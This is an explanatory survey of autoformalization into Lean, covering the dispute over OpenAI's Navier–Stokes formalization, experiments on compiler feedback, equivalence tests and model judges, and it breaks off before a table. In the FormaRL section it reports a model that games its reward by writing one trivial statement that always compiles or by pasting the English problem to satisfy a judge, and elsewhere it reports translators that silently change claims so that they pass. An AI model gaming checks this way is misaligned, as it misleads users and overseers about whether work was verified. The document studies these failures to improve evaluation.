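The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth. Its official statement lists four alternatives, A to D, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. Under A and B, smooth solutions exist, while under C and D, they can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid.

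OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that an internal system had proved breakdown, and released a written proof and a Lean formalization. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the formalization and its verification took a further 17 hours with the model GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes two theorems. The theorem for alternative C states that, for every positive viscosity, one can choose a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force so that no smooth solution continues for all time with bounded kinetic energy. Alternative D is the periodic version, without the energy condition. Small changes to these statements would matter, as they do in exercises. If one had to choose the starting flow and the force before the viscosity, the same choice would have to work for every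 viscosity. Dropping the energy condition from C would strengthen the theorem, because it would then also have to exclude solutions with unbounded energy.

According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took this statement from the collection and changed only its imports, attributes, namespace and notation. The wording therefore came from people who had no reason to fit it to OpenAI's proof. Formal proofs of statements already in the collection also confirmed two other newly announced results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. But the collection has needed 291 repairs, so a statement's origin there is only evidence that it is faithful and doesn't guarantee it.

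In the dispute that followed in October, Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but argue that it doesn't verify the written proof because some intermediate results differ between the two versions. They print the relevant code for two examples.

The first is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. It concerns a function F on a two-dimensional torus and the solution φ of Nφ = F, where N is the derivative in a fixed direction. The written version bounds the first m derivatives of φ by the first m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean version needs m + 5. To solve for φ, one divides each Fourier coefficient of F by a number that can be small, which can enlarge the coefficient by a factor proportional to the frequency. With m + 4 derivatives, the remaining terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, fast enough for a sum in two dimensions to converge. The Lean proof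 uses a sum with the inverse fourth power, so it needs one more derivative and its estimate is strictly weaker. Since F is smooth, the extra derivative always exists, and the final Lean theorem evidently doesn't need the sharper estimate.

The other example is the bound (10.19), a step in proving that two solutions coincide. The written version bounds an integral using only a measure of the size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean version also involves the gradient of that difference and is proved differently. It is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time rather than almost every time. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the two bounds are hard to compare.

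The critics found support for both examples by asking GPT-6 Astra, but their prompts already expressed concern about a mistranslation, which can lead a model to find fault. They also traced the differences through the code by hand, and anyone can check the lines they quote.

How serious the mismatches are depends on what OpenAI claimed. According to its description, the repository contains "formalizations of the results presented in" its papers. The two examples contradict that description if "results" includes the lemmas, but not if it means only the headline theorems. Either way, anyone who wants to know whether the written proof is correct still has to read it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is wrong.

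Their other points are warnings about possible errors. In one experiment, they gave ChatGPT a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 for x ≥ −1, with a proof based on the false factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for this argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof using the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the compiled file did not support the argument they had submitted. Based on preliminary checks, they also think OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations very likely contains substantial mistranslations, but they give no example. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to any of this.

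## Experiments on compiler feedback: which errors it removes

Audits and repair records list the errors that got through, but they can't show what a model would have written without a particular check. Finding that out requires running the same model with and without the check. The elaborator is the check developers use most. In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) measured how using it changes the mix of errors.

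### Accepted or rejected, right or wrong

They had DeepSeek V4-Pro translate the 186 test problems of ProofNet#. For each translation, they recorded whether Lean's elaborator accepted it and whether Claude Opus 4.7 judged it equivalent to the benchmark's reference formalization. If Lean rejected a translation, Opus judged whether it would be equivalent with the Lean errors fixed. These two results sort the translations into four groups, and the misformalizations are in the "accepted but wrong" group.

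Dai and colleagues compared four methods:

- One-shot: the model gets a single attempt.
- Lean-Retry: the model sees Lean's errors and gets up to three more attempts.
- Sample-Filter: the model writes four translations without seeing any errors, and a program keeps the first one that Lean accepts.
- SAF: the model fills in a form with fields for variables, hypotheses and conclusion, which a short fixed program turns into Lean. The model can revise the form three times after seeing Lean's errors.

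| Method | Accepted and right | Accepted but wrong | Rejected but right | Rejected and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 95 | 16 | 61 | 14 |
| Lean-Retry | 131 | 10 | 41 | 4 |
| Sample-Filter | 131 | 11 | 37 | 7 |
| SAF | 129 | 11 | 39 | 7 |

Each use of the elaborator added 34 to 36 correct statements. The number of statements that were accepted but wrong fell by 5 or 6, too small a change to distinguish from chance with 186 problems.

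On miniF2F, Opus judged only the one-shot translations. Of the 244 statements, Lean accepted 163 that were right and 24 that were wrong, and rejected 51 that were right and 6 that were wrong. Accepted but wrong statements were about as common as on ProofNet# (9.8% against 8.6%), while rejected but right ones were less common (20.9% against 32.8%). This suggests that the more complicated types in university mathematics mainly cause errors that Lean reports. However, these counts give a rejection rate of 23.4%, while another table in the paper gives 12.7% for the same model and problems.

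### Where each exercise ended up

Many exercises changed outcome between the one-shot run and Lean-Retry, which the totals do not show. The table below tracks each exercise from the first run to the second. The entries for statements that Lean still rejected are derived by subtraction.

| One-shot result | Accepted and right after retries | Accepted but wrong | Still rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right (95) | 92 | 3 | 0 |
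| Accepted but wrong (16) | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Rejected but right (61) | 23 | 1 | 37 |
| Rejected and wrong (14) | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Of the 36 additional correct statements, 23 had been right but rejected, so Dai and colleagues attribute 64% of the gain to repaired type errors, a broad category here that includes misspelled library names. They also report that 14 of the 16 original misformalizations were corrected, while 8 new ones appeared.

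Error messages can't explain why those 14 statements went from wrong to right, because Lean had already accepted them and had no errors to report. Either DeepSeek wrote a different first draft in the second run, or Opus gave a different verdict. Both runs used temperature 0, which is meant to make a model repeat its answer to the same prompt, yet 17 of the 111 initially accepted statements were judged right in one run and wrong in the other. A second one-shot run would show how many verdicts change without any feedback.

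Lean had rejected 75 statements. Retrying got 30 of them accepted, of which 25 were correct and 5 were wrong. Feedback therefore accounts for at most 25 of the 36 additional correct statements. If the initially accepted statements had kept their verdicts, misformalizations would have risen from 16 to 21.

Sample-Filter also recovered 23 of the 61 rejected-but-right statements, without showing the model any error messages. With about four model calls per problem, showing the model Lean's errors seems to help no more than having it try again. One reason is that an error message often doesn't contain the solution. For an exercise on solvable groups, DeepSeek wrote `Solvable`, but Mathlib's name is `IsSolvable`. Lean reported an unknown identifier, and the model changed the notation of a different hypothesis. Sixteen statements stayed rejected but right under all four methods, and invented library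 names were the common cause.

### How far to trust the verdicts

No Lean expert checked Opus's verdicts. Dai and colleagues cite a precision of about 95%, but this figure measures agreement with GTED, a program that compares the structure of two formal statements. When GTED rated a translation as similar to the reference, Opus usually agreed. This is little evidence of Opus's accuracy on the many translations that GTED rated as different.

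The share of correct statements measured by GTED was 44.1% both before and after Lean-Retry, whereas the share measured by Opus rose from 51.1% to 70.4%. Dai and colleagues attribute the gap to the model restructuring its statements to satisfy the elaborator, in ways that preserve the meaning but that GTED penalizes. Some of the differences are harmless. In one case, the two programs' inputs differed only in whether a function type had an arrow or a `∀`, which mean the same thing in Lean.

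But the largest group of disputed statements contains changes such as a quantifier moved across an existential, or an "if and only if" reduced to an implication. These changes can be harmless in a particular theorem, but they are also typical misformalizations. The group grew from 14 statements in the one-shot run to 30 with Lean-Retry and 35 with Sample-Filter. Sample-Filter shows the model no errors, so error messages can't fully explain the growth. If Opus misjudged even a few of these statements, the number of accepted but wrong statements did not stay flat.

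The paper is also inconsistent about replacing "any field of size 2" with the specific field `ZMod 2`, which it lists first as an error of meaning and later as a harmless change of notation.

In two of the original 16 misformalizations, the fault was in the reference. One exercise is to prove that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is not an integer. The reference in ProofNet#, itself a corrected benchmark, instead sums n copies of 1/(n + 2), which gives n/(n + 2). At n = 0 this is 0, an integer, so the reference is false. DeepSeek's translation had the right sum, and Opus correctly marked it as different from the reference.

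### Repairs that change the claim

A type error tells a model that two parts of a formula don't fit together. It doesn't say which part to change. Take the claim that (p − 4)² is positive for every prime p, which is true because 4 is not prime. A model might first write

```
theorem draft (p : ℤ) (hp : Nat.Prime p) : 0 < (p - 4) ^ 2
```

Lean rejects this because `Nat.Prime` applies to natural numbers and p is an integer. Lean converts natural numbers to integers automatically, but not the other way round. The shortest repair is to change one letter:

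```
theorem repaired (p : ℕ) (hp : Nat.Prime p) : 0 < (p - 4) ^ 2
```

Lean accepts the new statement, but it is false. For p = 2, the subtraction now gives 0, so the square is also 0. A repair that keeps the meaning has to convert p before subtracting, as in `((p : ℤ) - 4) ^ 2`. The elaborator accepts both repairs, so its feedback does not lead the model to choose the longer one.

How often this happens is harder to say. In the Lean-Retry run, Opus judged that only 1 of the 24 rejected-but-right statements that gained acceptance ended up wrong. With SAF, 5 of the 94 statements accepted as first drafts were wrong (5%), compared with 6 of the 46 accepted after at least one repair (13%). Repairs may have introduced some of those errors, but the exercises that needed repairs were probably harder to begin with.

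*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' written proofs with Lean. Its translator sometimes changed claims that didn't type-check. For example, some students left out a transpose and multiplied matrices whose dimensions didn't match. The translator silently corrected the step, so Lean verified the corrected version instead of what the student wrote. Students discovered a mistake on 11 occasions because the verified claim, translated back into English, differed from what they had typed.

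Other developers try to prevent such changes. The repair prompt in *FormalEvolve* (2026) forbids changing the meaning but allows the model to edit types, among other things. The pipeline in *CAM-Bench* (2026) rejects any rewrite that strengthens an assumption, weakens a conclusion, drops a quantifier or alters which variables depend on which. Repairs can also affect hypotheses. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues say in *Sage* (2026) that compiler feedback alone often leads a model to drop or trivialize them.

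### Training on acceptance alone

Training a model on the elaborator's verdict pushes it more strongly toward statements that compile than letting it retry does. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and rewarded a translation only if Lean accepted it and a model judge found that it matched the problem. Without the judge, the model quickly learned to write the same simple statement for every problem, which Lean always accepted. With the judge but no Lean check, the model put the English problem into its answer, which satisfied the judge but wasn't a formalization.

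Training with both checks on 859 problems without reference translations raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 2.4% to 9.6% on textbook problems outside the training set. The collapse under the Lean check alone is an extreme case, but it shows that the acceptance rate can reach its maximum even when the output has nothing to do with the source.

### Adding a judge to the retry loop

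Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, trained a model, ATF, to call two tools while formalizing a problem. The first runs Lean on the statement and returns any error messages. The second uses two language models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, to check whether the statement matches the problem, and passes it only if both find that it does. ATF may use the second tool only after Lean has accepted the statement, and must return to the Lean check after every revision.

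Guo and colleagues first trained ATF on 24,000 examples of tool use, based on transcripts by Claude Sonnet 4. They then ran it on further competition problems and trained it on the attempts that passed both tools' checks. Finally, they trained it to prefer solutions with fewer revisions. They measured its results with no tools, with Lean alone and with both tools. The last column below is the difference between the two columns before it.

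| Benchmark | Tools | Accepted by Lean | Judged consistent | Accepted but judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH-Lite | none | 86.8% | 72.9% | 13.9% |
| FormalMATH-Lite | Lean | 97.9% | 81.1% | 16.8% |
| FormalMATH-Lite | Lean and judges | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.4% |
| ProverBench | none | 73.9% | 60.9% | 13.0% |
| ProverBench | Lean | 94.3% | 75.7% | 18.6% |
| ProverBench | Lean and judges | 94.3% | 89.8% | 4.5% |
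| CombiBench | none | 50.8% | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| CombiBench | Lean | 86.7% | 41.7% | 45.0% |
| CombiBench | Lean and judges | 86.7% | 65.4% | 21.3% |

On every benchmark, feedback from Lean alone produced more correct statements and more misformalizations. On CombiBench, half of the additional accepted statements were wrong. The share of errors among accepted statements barely changed (53% without tools, 52% with Lean), so the feedback helped more statements pass the elaborator without making them more faithful. This result is more consistent with the 75 rejected statements in the ProofNet# experiment than with that experiment's flat total.

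The large improvement in the rows with judges needs more caution, because the same two judges selected ATF's training examples, determined when it stopped revising, and scored the results. Guo and colleagues therefore had three experts review 100 statements per benchmark. The experts judged 95% correct on FormalMATH-Lite and 85% on ProverBench, close to the judges' figures, but only 49% on CombiBench. Lean had accepted 90% of those CombiBench statements, so 41% were accepted but wrong. For Goedel-Formalizer-V2, which doesn't call these tools, Lean accepted 60% and the experts judged 22% correct, so 38% were accepted but wrong. On CombiBench, ATF thus produced more than twice as many correct translations as Goedel-Formalizer-V2 and about as many misformalizations. The experts could read the judges' explanations, so their review was not fully independent.

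The paper's own showcase contains a missing side condition. A ladies' club has 100 members, each of whom has had tea with exactly 56 others. The 50 members of its board have all had tea with one another, and the task is to split the club into two groups with the same property. ATF represented the club as a graph and described the board like this:

```
∃ (S : Finset (Fin 100)), S.card = 50 ∧ ∀ u ∈ S, ∀ v ∈ S, G.Adj u v
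```

This requires every board member to have had tea with herself, because nothing says that u and v are different. Mathlib's simple graphs have no edge from a vertex to itself, so the hypothesis is impossible:

```
example (G : SimpleGraph (Fin 100)) (S : Finset (Fin 100))
    (hS : S.card = 50) (h : ∀ u ∈ S, ∀ v ∈ S, G.Adj u v) : False := by
  obtain ⟨u, hu⟩ := Finset.card_pos.mp (by omega : 0 < S.card)
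  exact G.irrefl (h u hu u hu)
```

Lean rejected the first draft only because of how it wrote two quantifiers together. ATF fixed only that, and the judges then called the formalization exact, even though the theorem is vacuously true.

Retrying against a fallible judge also gives wrong statements several chances to pass. Huang and colleagues found that a small judge rejected 79.7% of wrong ProofNet translations. They estimated a 16% chance that it would reject eight wrong attempts in a row (0.797^8), which assumes that its mistakes are independent.

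### A model that criticizes its own translation

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained ReForm, a model that writes a statement, criticizes it and revises it within a single answer. It relies on Lean and other models only during training. A system built on Qwen3-235B first produced 447,508 examples of drafts with criticism. During reinforcement learning, ReForm was then rewarded when its final statement passed both Lean and the judge CriticLean-14B, and separately for accurate criticism, as judged by Qwen3-235B.

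| Benchmark | Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B: accepted | consistent | ReForm-32B: accepted | consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 97.1% | 82.0% | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| ProofNet | 71.5% | 50.5% | 82.3% | 70.4% |
| PutnamBench | 74.2% | 41.4% | 83.1% | 62.3% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 66.7% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% |

On miniF2F the acceptance rates are identical, so the gain there comes entirely from statements whose meaning changed. In one example, the problem asks which x gives the minimum of x² − 14x + 3, with the answer 7. ReForm first wrote that the value at 7 is at most the value at any x. It then criticized this draft for not identifying 7 as the minimizer, which isn't quite right, since that is what the inequality means. But the revision added that no other x reaches the same value, so the new statement does answer "which x". Lean's feedback could not have prompted this addition,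 because the weaker draft was already well typed.

The scores in the table come from Qwen3-235B, which was also used to help produce the training examples and to reward the criticism. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with CriticLean-14B, which they call independent, and ReForm kept its lead, but CriticLean-14B had been used to reward ReForm's final statements. Human review provides better evidence. Reviewers accepted 86.1% of the smaller ReForm-8B's translations on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, compared with the 87.7% and 65.6% accepted by Qwen3-235B. Chen and colleagues report no human review of the competing models, so the size of the lead is known only from the two judges' scores.

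To test the judges, the team built ConsistencyCheck from the 859 formal statements in miniF2F and ProofNet. Two annotators compared each statement with its English version, and a third settled disagreements. They found errors in 16.4% of the miniF2F statements and 38.5% of the ProofNet statements. Earlier reviewers had reported about 40% for miniF2F and 31.8% for ProofNet, so these rates depend heavily on the reviewers' standards. Qwen3-235B's judgments matched the annotators' on 82.9% of the statements.

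Other teams differ in how far they separate the judge used for training or feedback from the judge used for evaluation. *MathForm* (2026) uses one judging prompt to select training data, compute rewards and evaluate the result. Huang and colleagues trained mostly with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and evaluated with a smaller Qwen model. Hirtz and colleagues' system revised its statements using one judge's criticism, and a different model, Gemma4-31B, gave the final scores. With four attempts per problem, their system translated 73.3% of a set of olympiad problems correctly, compared with 42.0% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2. The systems use different underlying models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the criticism alone.

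Neither Guo and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report which types of error remain after training. Chen and colleagues name misread quantifier scopes, overlooked constraints and mishandled edge cases as typical failures of models that translate in one pass, but they don't count them before or after training. ConsistencyCheck could help because its annotators gave a reason for every statement they rejected. In one ProofNet exercise, they noted that √11 had become 11 and "degree at most 80" had become "degree less than 80". Sorting such comments by type would give a count for the human-written statements, and the same annotators also reviewed ReForm's output.

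## Tests that try to prove two formal statements equivalent

Language models gave most of the verdicts in the feedback experiments, and nobody can check those verdicts the way Lean checks a proof. If a problem has a reference formalization, Lean can do part of the comparison instead. A program tries to prove the model's statement (the candidate) from the reference, then the reference from the candidate. It counts the two as equivalent only if both attempts succeed.

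### One pair, step by step

*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind called BEq. The paper illustrates it with two versions of an exercise to show that a group with an even number of elements has an element other than 1 that is its own inverse.

```
variable {G : Type*} [Group G] [Fintype G]

theorem sQ (hQ : Even (Fintype.card G)) : ∃ x : G, x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹
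theorem sP (hP : Fintype.card G % 2 = 0) : ∃ x : G, x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹
```

The versions differ only in how they express evenness. To derive `sP` from `sQ`, BEq does the following:

1. It gives `sQ` the proof `sorry`, so that Lean treats it as a known theorem.
2. It runs `exact?`, a tactic that searches the hypotheses and the library for a result that finishes the proof.
3. If that fails, it asks a language model for several short proofs and runs each one in Lean.
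4. It accepts this direction if at least one proof works and uses `sQ`.

A two-line proof is enough here. One line turns `hP` into the statement that the number of elements is even, and the other applies `sQ`. BEq then repeats the process with the two statements' roles swapped. Neither direction requires proving that the self-inverse element exists, which is the actual exercise.

Lean has a simpler built-in comparison, definitional equality, which unfolds definitions and computes. It is too strict for this purpose because, for a natural number n, it treats n + 0 as equal to n but not 0 + n.

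### Why the tactics are restricted

BEq limits the language model to eleven tactics to keep a strong prover from simply solving the exercise. These tactics handle steps such as introducing a variable, supplying a witness or rewriting with an equation. The list leaves out induction and the arithmetic solvers.

*SemantEq* tested GPT-5.6 Sol without such limits. It gave the model 104 pairs of statements that differed in meaning and told it to prove each statement in a pair from the other by any technique. The model's proofs compiled in both directions for 45 pairs.

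`exact?` can still get around the restrictions, because it searches the whole library. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) tightens this step in a successor called BEq+, which uses no language model and runs on an ordinary processor. BEq+ first tries a version of `exact?` that may use only the assumed statement. If that fails, it matches the two conclusions and tries to derive the assumed theorem's hypotheses from the goal's. As a last resort, it proves the assumed theorem's conclusion as an intermediate fact and continues from there.

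The later steps use stronger tactics, some of which can finish a proof without using the assumed statement. In one example, the reference states that any two disjoint closed sets in a metric space are contained in disjoint open sets. The candidate's conclusion is only that the two closed sets are disjoint, which is already one of its hypotheses. *SemantEq* reports that BEq+ accepts the pair as equivalent. When proving the reference from the candidate, BEq+ finds the reference's theorem in Mathlib and never uses the candidate.

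*SemantEq* deals with this by inspecting the finished proof. Its programs accept only proofs built from a few kinds of step, mainly logical rearrangement, rewriting with the library's equations, and changes of variable. They also check that the proof relies on the assumed statement.

### How often the tests agree with people

For these tests, precision is the share of accepted pairs that people also call equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the test accepts.

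Liu and colleagues had experts label 200 translations of ProofNet exercises, half by OpenAI's o1-preview and half by the team's own model. The published percentages imply that 70 were equivalent to their references. BEq accepted 51 of these and none of the other 130. Definitional equality accepted 8 of the 70. A majority vote over 16 answers from the language model DeepSeek-V2.5 accepted 60 of the 70 but also accepted 25 wrong translations.

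Later tests of BEq and BEq+ found lower recall. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) applied BEq to translations by Herald. Poiroux and colleagues built ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 labelled translations, to evaluate BEq+, and *SemantEq* reran BEq+ on 1,303 of them.

| Test | Translations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq, original study | ProofNet | 100% | 72.9% |
| BEq, rerun | miniF2F, by Herald | 98.3% | 46.7% |
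| BEq, rerun | ProofNet, by Herald | 100% | 16.3% |
| Restricted `exact?` alone | ProofNetVerif | 100% | 30.9% |
| BEq+ | ProofNetVerif | 98.0% | 48.3% |
| BEq+, rerun | ProofNetVerif, original labels | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| BEq+, rerun | ProofNetVerif, revised labels | 95.8% | 61.8% |

The last two rows differ because *SemantEq* reviewed the 471 pairs labelled equivalent and changed 102 of the labels. The most common defect was a claim in the candidate that is absent from the reference. By the new labels, 100 of BEq+'s 241 apparent misses were correct rejections. But the reviewers picked 88 of the 102 pairs because their own programs had failed to accept them, so the new labels may favour those programs. The reviewers also used a stricter criterion than the original annotators, which explains at least eight of the changes.

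Low recall makes these tests understate a model's accuracy, although they may still rank models correctly. Poiroux and colleagues compared BEq+ scores with accuracy as judged by humans for 65 combinations of model and method on ProofNet#. The Pearson correlation was 0.974, and the Kendall coefficient, which measures agreement in ranking, was 0.872. The share of statements that Lean accepts correlated less closely with human judgments, with coefficients of 0.655 and 0.560. *DRIFT* (2025), which describes a translation system, cites the BEq+ correlations to justify using the test instead of human review.

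Despite these correlations, BEq+ can understate improvements. When GPT-4o wrote 50 translations and a program filtered them and chose one, its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 45.1% according to human reviewers, but only from 18.5% to 23.4% according to BEq+. The systems in the main results also ranged from 3.3% to 45.1% accuracy, and systems that far apart are easier to rank than similar ones.

### Failed proofs of equivalent statements

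A failed equivalence proof doesn't show that two statements differ. *SemantEq* compares two versions of a 1996 olympiad problem that average 90 numbers. One multiplies the sum by 1/90, and the other divides each term by 90. Proving them equivalent takes two library equations, one to rewrite the multiplication as division by 90 and one to move the division inside the sum. The paper's search program tries only one such equation by default, so it rejects the pair, but it accepts the pair when allowed two.

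A longer search usually doesn't help. The program accepted 266 of 407 equivalent pairs, and with about nine times as much computing time it accepted only three more. Many of the remaining pairs need a step that the program can't take, such as constructing a new object before applying the assumed statement, or proving an equation that Mathlib lacks.

A language model can take such steps. GPT-5.6 Sol, now told to derive every part of the goal from the assumed statement, wrote proofs that passed the inspection in *SemantEq* for 330 of the 407 pairs. BEq+ accepted 245, so at least 85 of the 162 pairs it missed had an acceptable proof.

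### What each direction reveals

If the test proves only that the reference implies the candidate, the candidate appears to be weaker than the reference, and if it proves only the converse, the candidate appears to be stronger.

Take the claim that a sequence which never increases is bounded above, with the quantifiers swapped in the candidate:

```
theorem reference (a : ℕ → ℝ) (h : ∀ n, a (n + 1) ≤ a n) :
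    ∃ C, ∀ n, a n ≤ C := by
  sorry

theorem candidate (a : ℕ → ℝ) (h : ∀ n, a (n + 1) ≤ a n) :
    ∀ n, ∃ C, a n ≤ C := by
  intro n
  cases' reference a h with C hC
  exact ⟨C, hC n⟩
```

The reference implies the candidate, but no rearrangement of the candidate gives a single bound. The test therefore proves only one direction and correctly identifies the candidate as weaker.

This diagnosis depends on the restrictions. The reference is a true theorem, since a(0) is an upper bound, so a prover that may use induction can prove it without the candidate, and the pair would then pass as equivalent. A test can also be too strict. The candidate has a one-line proof that takes C = a(n), so a program that rejects proofs which don't need the assumed statement might also reject the derivation of the candidate from the reference. The two statements would then seem unrelated.

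Now drop the hypothesis from the sample theorem `exists_smaller`:

```
theorem reference (x : ℕ) (h : x > 0) : ∃ y, y < x
theorem candidate (x : ℕ) : ∃ y, y < x
```

The reference follows from the candidate by `exact candidate x`. Proving the candidate from the reference requires a proof that x > 0, which is not available. So the candidate is stronger, and here it is also false. The version of Axler's exercise without finite dimension should give the same one-way result, although it is true.

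#### Published one-way results

The main results for BEq and BEq+ only say whether a pair passed. *SemantEq* does publish counts of pairs for which a program accepted both directions, one or neither:

| Proofs from | Equivalent pairs (407): both | one | neither | Different pairs (104): both | one | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 245 | 29 | 133 | 2 | 26 | 76 |
| *SemantEq*'s search | 266 | 58 | 83 | 0 | 34 | 70 |
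| GPT-5.6 Sol, inspected | 330 | 50 | 27 | 0 | 67 | 37 |

A proof in only one direction is a poor sign that two statements really differ. Of the 55 pairs for which BEq+ proved a single direction, 29 were equivalent. With the language model's proofs, 50 of 117 such pairs were equivalent. These shares depend on the mix of pairs, and the non-equivalent pairs here are unusually subtle, since human annotators had originally labelled almost all of them equivalent. The two zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the reviewers relabelled most of the non-equivalent pairs after the programs had failed to accept both directions.

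The table also doesn't separate the two directions, so it can't show whether weaker candidates were more common than stronger ones. It doesn't sort the pairs by type of error either. Running the test on planted quantifier swaps and dropped hypotheses would show how often it gets the direction right for each type of error.

A one-way result can mislead even when it is correct. An exercise from Walter Rudin's analysis textbook asks for a proof that a lower bound of a nonempty set is at most an upper bound. The reference formalization states this for partial orders. The candidate is weaker because it covers only linear orders, in which any two elements are comparable. But Rudin's ordered sets are linear, so the candidate is closer to the book.

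### Comparing the structure of two statements

*ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a proof fails, a proof-based test doesn't indicate how similar the two statements are. *ASSESS* and the GTED paper, whose rerun of BEq appears above, measure structural similarity instead. GTED turns each statement into a tree with its operators at the branching points, then adds up the weights of the edits needed to turn one tree into the other.

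A plain count of edits handles quantifier order badly, because it can score a swap of quantifiers as a smaller change than a harmless rewording. In the tree for `∀ n, ∃ C, a n ≤ C`, the node for `∀ n` is at the top, with `∃ C` directly below it. Swapping them takes two edits, one to delete `∀ n` and one to reinsert it below `∃ C`, however long the rest of the statement is. Rewording `Even (card G)` as `card G % 2 = 0` takes four edits, one to change "even" to an equals sign and three to add nodes for `%`, 2 and 0.

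According to *SemantEq*, GTED puts both statements into a standard form, then gives smaller penalties to some changes, such as renaming a bound variable. *ASSESS* also tries to take meaning into account and reports the best results so far on its own benchmark, EPLA, which has 1,247 expert-annotated pairs of formal statements. Smaller penalties like GTED's bring equivalent statements closer together, but they don't raise the penalty for a quantifier swap. To catch one, a measure needs a special penalty for moving one kind of quantifier past the other, or a strict cut-off.

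A strict cut-off also rejects harmless rewordings, as GTED did in the ProofNet# experiment by Dai and colleagues. Readers can't tell from a similarity score which of two statements is stronger.

### The need for a reference

All these methods compare a candidate with a formal reference statement, not with the English original, so a candidate that has the same error as the reference passes. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against using BEq with poor references, and Poiroux and colleagues corrected ProofNet partly for this reason.

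In research mathematics, reference statements exist only for results that people have already formalized. Poiroux and colleagues collected 619 such theorems from six Lean projects. Given only the English statement, GPT-4o matched the reference on 1.5% of them, as measured by BEq+. This rose to 24.6% when the model was also given the earlier part of the theorem's source file, with proofs removed, because that part contains definitions and notation the theorem uses. Someone translating a new result may have neither the file nor a reference.

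As *SemantEq* describes it, *ShadowBench* (2026), by Han and colleagues, tests each candidate against several auxiliary statements instead of a single reference. A language model drafts the statements for each problem, and experts review them. To get full credit, a candidate must imply each statement and follow from all of them together. A candidate with a missing conclusion would fail the first requirement, and one with an added claim would usually fail the second. Each new problem still needs its own set of statements, and experts must judge whether they are faithful.

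## Model judges tested on real and planted errors

Most new statements have no reference formalization, so a person or a language model has to read the English and the Lean version and decide whether they match. For large collections, a language model almost always does this.

### Comparing directly or translating back

The simplest method is to give a model the original statement and the Lean version and ask whether they mean the same thing. Lee and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 this way to label errors in the algebra exercises. The other method is back-translation, in which a model that sees only the Lean statement translates it into English, and a model then compares the translation with the original. The vote that filtered FormalMATH used this method. The comparison requires no knowledge of Lean, and the original wording can't influence the translation.

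But the translator may correct the statement without meaning to. Wang and colleagues warn that back-translation can hide errors in this way, though they don't measure how often it happens. Two invented renderings show how it could. The first uses the hypothesis of FormalMATH's divisor-sum theorem:

```
∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n
```

The Lean statement covers every natural number n, including 0. Mathematicians rarely talk about the divisors of 0, however, so a fluent translator might write "for every positive integer n, the terms a(d) for the divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ". This translation restores the word "positive", which is missing from the Lean statement, so the comparison shows no difference.

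The statement `∀ n, ∃ C, a n ≤ C` is true of every sequence, but swapping its quantifiers turns it into the claim that the sequence is bounded above. A translator could make this error by writing "a(n) ≤ C for all n, for some constant C", or just "the sequence a is bounded above". The accurate rendering, "for every n there is a C, which may depend on n, with a(n) ≤ C", is clumsy and trivial, so a model might well write a more meaningful statement instead.

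Asking for a literal translation should reduce both problems. It doesn't help with truncated subtraction, which looks like ordinary subtraction in English, as in FormalMATH problem 5164. A judge that compares the two versions directly can at least detect that the variables are natural numbers. But it can also misread the Lean statement as the expected claim, as the translator can, without showing the mistake.

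### Six questions about 92 problems

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested direct comparison on 92 problems from FormalMATH, ProofNet, ProverBench and CombiBench. They chose problems whose errors were known from user reports or from comparing a benchmark with its corrected version. For each problem they asked a model six separate yes-or-no questions, one per type of error, for a total of 552 answers. Each prompt defined one type of error, gave three worked examples and told the model to answer "no" if the statement had only other types of error.

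GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, reported 91% of the real errors (a recall of 0.91), but only 24% of its reports were right (a precision of 0.24). The published rates imply that between 80 and 90 of the 552 answers should have been "yes". GPT-5.2 therefore missed about 8 errors and gave roughly 320 warnings, more than three per problem, of which about 240 were false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better, with a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.30. A program that always answered "no" would have found no errors but would have been right about 85% of the time, compared with 54.6% for GPT-5.2 and 68.1% for Sonnet.

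The count of false alarms may be too high, because the labels record only errors people had already noticed. If a judge found a new error, it would count as a false alarm. This is a real possibility in benchmarks where people keep finding errors, such as ProverBench.

To compare types of error, the team used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

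F1 is 1 for a perfect judge and is low if either P or R is low. GPT-5.2's overall rates give 2 · 0.24 · 0.91 / 1.15, or about 0.38. (The paper prints 0.37, perhaps because it averages over benchmarks.) These are the scores by type, with extended reasoning except in the last column:

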